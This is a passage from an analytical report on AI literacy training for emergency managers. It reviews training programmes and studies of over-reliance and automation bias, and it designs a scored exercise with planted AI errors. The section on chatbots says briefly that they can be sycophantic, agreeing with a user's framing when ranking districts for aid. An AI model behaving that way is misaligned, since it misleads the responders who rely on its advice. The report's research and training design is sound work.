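The team behind the drone damage assessments in Florida offers a course that comes closer. Texas A&M (2025) held the two-hour course online in September 2025 for emergency management and public safety staff with no knowledge of AI. Participants learned to interpret the system's building and road maps and match its damage labels to FEMA's standards, and they used scenarios to learn its limitations and blind spots.

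They also learned to tell drone teams what altitude, flight pattern and image resolution the system needs. Low-resolution images had made the results at Dekle Beach unusable. An emergency manager who knows what images to request can prevent that failure instead of having to detect it afterwards.

Participants in Texas A&M's course had to pass a written test. Passing can show that they know blurred images are a problem, but not that they would reject a faulty but normal-looking map at 02:00 with a crew waiting for instructions. The course description doesn't report test results or compare participants' decisions before and after the course.

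Two larger programmes are still at the planning stage. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes an education programme from the Markle Foundation's AI initiative, AIDE. It would offer short modules, in person or online, at conferences and through professional associations. The modules might cover AI basics, writing prompts, handling data and evaluating vendors, and the programme would also address when AI is appropriate and how to check its output. AIDE plans pilots that will produce training guides and review procedures for other agencies, but it has not said how it will measure whether participants make better decisions.

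SAPEA proposes adding AI literacy to the training programmes and exercises of the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries help one another in disasters. Responders would practise using AI under time pressure. Analysts and policymakers would get separate training in using AI, including how to write prompts, and in avoiding bias and overconfidence when making decisions with it. SAPEA argues that during a crisis people tend to discard technology they feel uncomfortable with, so the training is meant to reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

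This is still a proposal. UCP Knowledge Network's *Do you know how AI can be used in crisis management?* presents SAPEA's options as a starting point for discussion. PSCE (2026), a European public safety organisation, co-hosted a webinar in March, and one of the speakers had worked on the review. The speakers agreed that AI needs human oversight, but a single webinar gives people little chance to practise that oversight.

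| Provider | Audience and length | Main content | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOHSEP, Louisiana | Emergency management staff, 8 hours | How AI works and where to use it | None |
| Oklahoma conference courses | Emergency managers new to AI, 1 or 2 days | Operating chatbots | None |
| Public Sector Network | Incident and duty officers, analysts | Finding uses and applying AI | None |
| ENSOSP, France | Fire officers | Training delivered with AI | None |
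| Texas A&M | Emergency and public safety staff, 2 hours | Reading one tool's maps, including its blind spots | None, though participants take a test |
| AIDE | Emergency managers, short modules | Planned: basics, use, checking outputs, buying | Not yet running |
| SAPEA proposal | Responders, analysts, policymakers | Proposed: use under pressure, bias, overconfidence | Not yet running |

None of these programmes has data on whether it improves how people rely on AI. Some may well be good, but an agency choosing between them can compare only their length, price and content.

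### Telling suspicion from better judgement

Even a provider that did measure decisions could easily misread the results. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 outputs are right. Before a course, trainees accept 90% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. They accept 72 right outputs and reject 8 wrong ones, so they make 80 right decisions, as many as if they had accepted everything.

The course includes alarming examples of AI failures. Afterwards, the trainees accept 70% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. They now accept only 56 right outputs and reject 12 wrong ones, making 68 right decisions. The provider might still report the course as a success because over-reliance has fallen by a third.

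| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | Gap between acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 80 | 30 points |
| After a course that breeds suspicion | 56 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 68 | 30 points |
| After a course that improves judgement | 70 (87.5%) | 6 (30%) | 84 | 57.5 points |

The suspicious trainees accept fewer right outputs and fewer wrong ones, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so they have not become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The course in the last row reduces over-reliance much more, and its trainees accept only two fewer right outputs, so the gap nearly doubles.

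The alarming course makes trainees reject 16 more correct outputs and accept 4 fewer wrong ones. That extra suspicion is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could be true of a tool that declares bridges safe. But a one-line rule telling staff to be more cautious could have much the same effect as the two-day course.

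A course could also make trainees accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, as the display with the most information did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Trainees' scores would rise as long as the AI was usually right, but they would be no better at judging when to rely on it.

### Does learning about AI change what people do?

Many evaluations of training rely on people's own reports of how much they know or how they feel. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an activity in which participants play the part of a language model being trained. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the activity and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The paper suggests this happened because both groups had heard about AI's limitations.

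Trust could fall after either course in the table, the one that makes people suspicious or the one that improves their judgement, so a fall in trust doesn't show that judgement improved. Higher literacy scores don't show it either, since people who feel they understand AI may check it less.

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly assigned people to receive no tutorial or one of several short ones before making decisions with a model's help, and measured how much they relied on it. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves, in cases where they could do better than the model. None of the tutorials changed how much the less able participants relied on the model.

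A warning about a model's weak points is probably most useful to someone who can work out the right answer without the model. An experienced forecaster who hears that a model performs badly in small river basins can form an independent view of tonight's flood, while a new colleague may know only that the forecast is doubtful. AI training may therefore depend on knowledge of floods, buildings or emergency calls, and cannot replace it.

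Knowledge of the task does not always protect people from wrong AI advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on praise, tutors resisted wrong advice significantly better than online participants when the AI gave only its answer, but not when it also gave a written explanation.

A little experience of AI might even increase over-reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with somewhat more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. If training has the same effect as experience, a short introduction could turn sceptics into over-reliant users. However, the study did not assign levels of experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

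People have also remained susceptible to bad advice after longer training. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, their scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

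All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But 20 hours of training, more than twice the length of Louisiana's course, did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. Training may still help people benefit more from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of doctors, notes recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive AI literacy training.

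### Meeting failures in training

Training can also let people experience a system's failures for themselves. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people who operated a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid failing to raise alarms, while others were only told that it might fail.

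Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the process more closely afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. The experience helped only with the kind of failure they had met. A dispatcher who practises with missing cardiac arrest alerts might listen more carefully when no alert appears, but still start resuscitation in response to a false alert.

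In a related experiment, also with simulated process control, people who experienced rare failures of a decision aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Another experiment compared an aid that stopped working with one that gave wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Emergency exercises often cover power cuts and lost connections. These results suggest that it is at least as important to practise for a system that keeps running but gives wrong advice.

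*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. The experiments do not really contradict this, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. But they were small and tested students on a simulation rather than people who work with such systems every day, so they are weak grounds for expecting training to have a large effect in an operations centre.

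Checking more may not be enough. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes several ways in which people come to follow wrong advice. Some do not look at the information that would contradict it, while others look but discount the information or do not take it in. Training that only tells people to "check the source" would help only those who had not looked.

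An aid's failures can also affect people too strongly. In a similar simulation, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people more strongly than successes did. SAPEA likewise warns of algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A training exercise built around one spectacular failure could easily produce suspicious trainees like those in the worked example.

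### An exercise with planted errors

These findings suggest that a better exercise would give trainees a mixture of right and wrong outputs, because a set containing only errors rewards people who reject everything. Some of the right outputs should look surprising, so that indiscriminate suspicion leads to wrong answers. The errors should be of several kinds, since practice with one kind may not carry over to another. Trainees also need access to information that would reveal each error, because otherwise they could catch it only by luck.

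A set of 20 cases for a county operations centre might look like this.

| Cases | Example | What would show whether to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 right and unremarkable | A flood warning after heavy rain | Rain gauges and river levels agree |
| 4 right but surprising | A flood warning on a dry day | The log shows that a dam upstream is releasing water |
| 2 wrong outputs | A chatbot summary puts 12,000 people without safe water | The cited report gives 1,200 |
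| 2 outside the tested conditions | A clear-looking damage map made from blurred images | The tool's scope note |
| 2 missing outputs | No cardiac arrest alert on an emergency call | The caller describes gasping |

Trainees would decide what to do in each case in the time they would have on duty. At an average of two minutes a case, the set would take 40 minutes. The trainer could start with several correct outputs, as in the mammogram experiment, because people usually start to over-rely on a tool after it has worked well for a while. Every item should carry a visible exercise label so that nobody mistakes a planted flood warning for a real one.

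The main results are the share of right outputs that trainees accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept. In the cases with a missing alert, a trainee who does nothing counts as accepting the error. The trainer should also record how long each decision took and which documents the trainee opened, because a trainee who opens report 14 and still repeats the figure of 12,000 has a different problem from one who never opened it.

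Trainees then need to hear the right answers and see which clue would have led to them. They should also learn, in terms they can use, how often the tool is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user, and suggest that AI literacy efforts include simple summaries of how a model is likely to behave. For example, an instructor could say that about 15 of every 100 labels are wrong, and that most errors involve houses whose damage is hidden under the roof. Such summaries would also counter the assumption that a chatbot that translates well is equally good at adding up casualty figures.

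To measure a course's effect, evaluators need to test trainees on one set of cases beforehand and a different set afterwards, because trainees may remember the answers if the cases are repeated. Half the trainees should start with each set, in case one is easier. A comparison group should take both sets without the course in between, because practice alone may improve scores. That group could take the course later, so nobody misses out.

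One person's results are too few to judge a course by. A trainee who accepts four of the six errors before the course and two afterwards may just have been lucky. With 25 trainees, each round includes 150 decisions about errors. If acceptance of errors falls from 60% to 40%, the margin of error on that 20-point drop is about 11 points either way. The true margin is somewhat wider because each trainee makes several of the decisions. Most local agencies have far fewer than 25 staff, so several would have to pool their results.

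Six errors in a 20-case exercise is far more than a good tool should make, but at a realistic error rate of 5%, the exercise would need 120 cases to include six. The trainer can instead measure how often trainees accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, then calculate the expected results at the tool's real error rate.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the trainees in the worked example would make about 87.5 right decisions in 100 before training, 69.5 after the course that makes them more suspicious, and 86.6 after the course that improves their judgement. Even the better course would slightly lower the score, because the AI makes so few errors to catch. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, though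 they may not. Telling trainees that the exercise contains many more errors than the real tool could stop them from expecting a mistake in every third alert.

### Chatbots and teams in the exercise

A live chatbot makes the exercise harder to score because its advice depends on what each trainee writes. It may also be sycophantic, tending to agree with what the user thinks. A trainee who asks "The east is worst off, isn't it?" may get a different ranking from a colleague who asks which district needs help most.

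In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, 2026), participants ranked items in survival scenarios with help from GPT-4o, and the researchers compared the rankings with those of experts. All participants watched a video on AI literacy and sycophancy. The experimental group also watched a second video with more on monitoring the chatbot's agreement and their own bias, and with five strategies for writing more critical prompts. The researchers scored the chatbot's advice separately from the participants' rankings. Without separate scores, a trainer could not tell whether a poor ranking came from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Simpler exercises can give everyone the same saved chatbot answer, but trainees then get no practice in asking questions.

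Individual practice also doesn't cover how people pass information to each other. In the levee example, the analyst knew about the failed gauge but the mayor did not, so the mayor could still have acted on the error even if the analyst had spotted it. SAPEA recommends that crisis teams define when to overrule an AI system and rehearse how to escalate a problem. A team version of the exercise could measure whether a warning about a bad output reaches the decision-maker, and how long that takes.

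*An AI-supported Method for Scalable Micro-Exercises for Crisis Training* (Granholm and Borglund, 2026) describes short tabletop exercises run in parallel by groups simulating emergency operations centres in three municipalities. Software transcribed the recordings, and AI tools such as ChatGPT helped to compare how the groups worked. The study is still under way, and its early findings concern documentation and review rather than reliance on AI. If trainers planted errors in the exercises, the same format could show when each group noticed a problem or let it pass. Trainers would need to check the transcripts, since ChatGPT could miss a quietly raised doubt.

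### When to repeat the training

Training goes out of date when the model changes. If a vendor updates its damage model every four months and an agency trains its staff once a year, just after an update, staff spend eight months of every year using versions they have never practised with. SAPEA lists the need for frequent updates as a disadvantage of its training proposal.

When an AI tool is updated, what staff learned about the old version's errors can become wrong as well as incomplete. For example, if staff have learned to reject maps made from blurred images and the vendor then fixes that weakness, they will start rejecting good maps. Habits such as opening the cited report or asking what conditions a tool was tested in should stay useful for longer.

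An agency can keep the input data and correct answers from its exercise and use them to test each new version of the model, rather than repeat the whole course after every update. If the model makes much the same mistakes, a short notice to staff will probably do. If it now gets the blurred images right but misplaces damage on apartment blocks, staff need a new exercise before they rely on it. Twenty cases chosen for their difficulty can reveal such a change, but they can't establish the new version's error rate.

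People also forget what they learn, and the experiments described here do not show how quickly. An agency could find out by testing its staff again some months later with fresh cases. In the worked example, the better course widened the gap between acceptance rates from 30 to 57.5 points. If the gap had shrunk to about 44 points after six months, half the gain would be gone, and a year would be too long to wait before repeating the exercise.

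Even this is a lot to organise for the many agencies with one employee or none. A state, a national authority or a university could prepare the cases, test each new version of the AI on them and send out a 40-minute exercise when the errors change. The exercise may be the only regular feedback that damage assessors and aid officials get, since they seldom learn which outputs were wrong.
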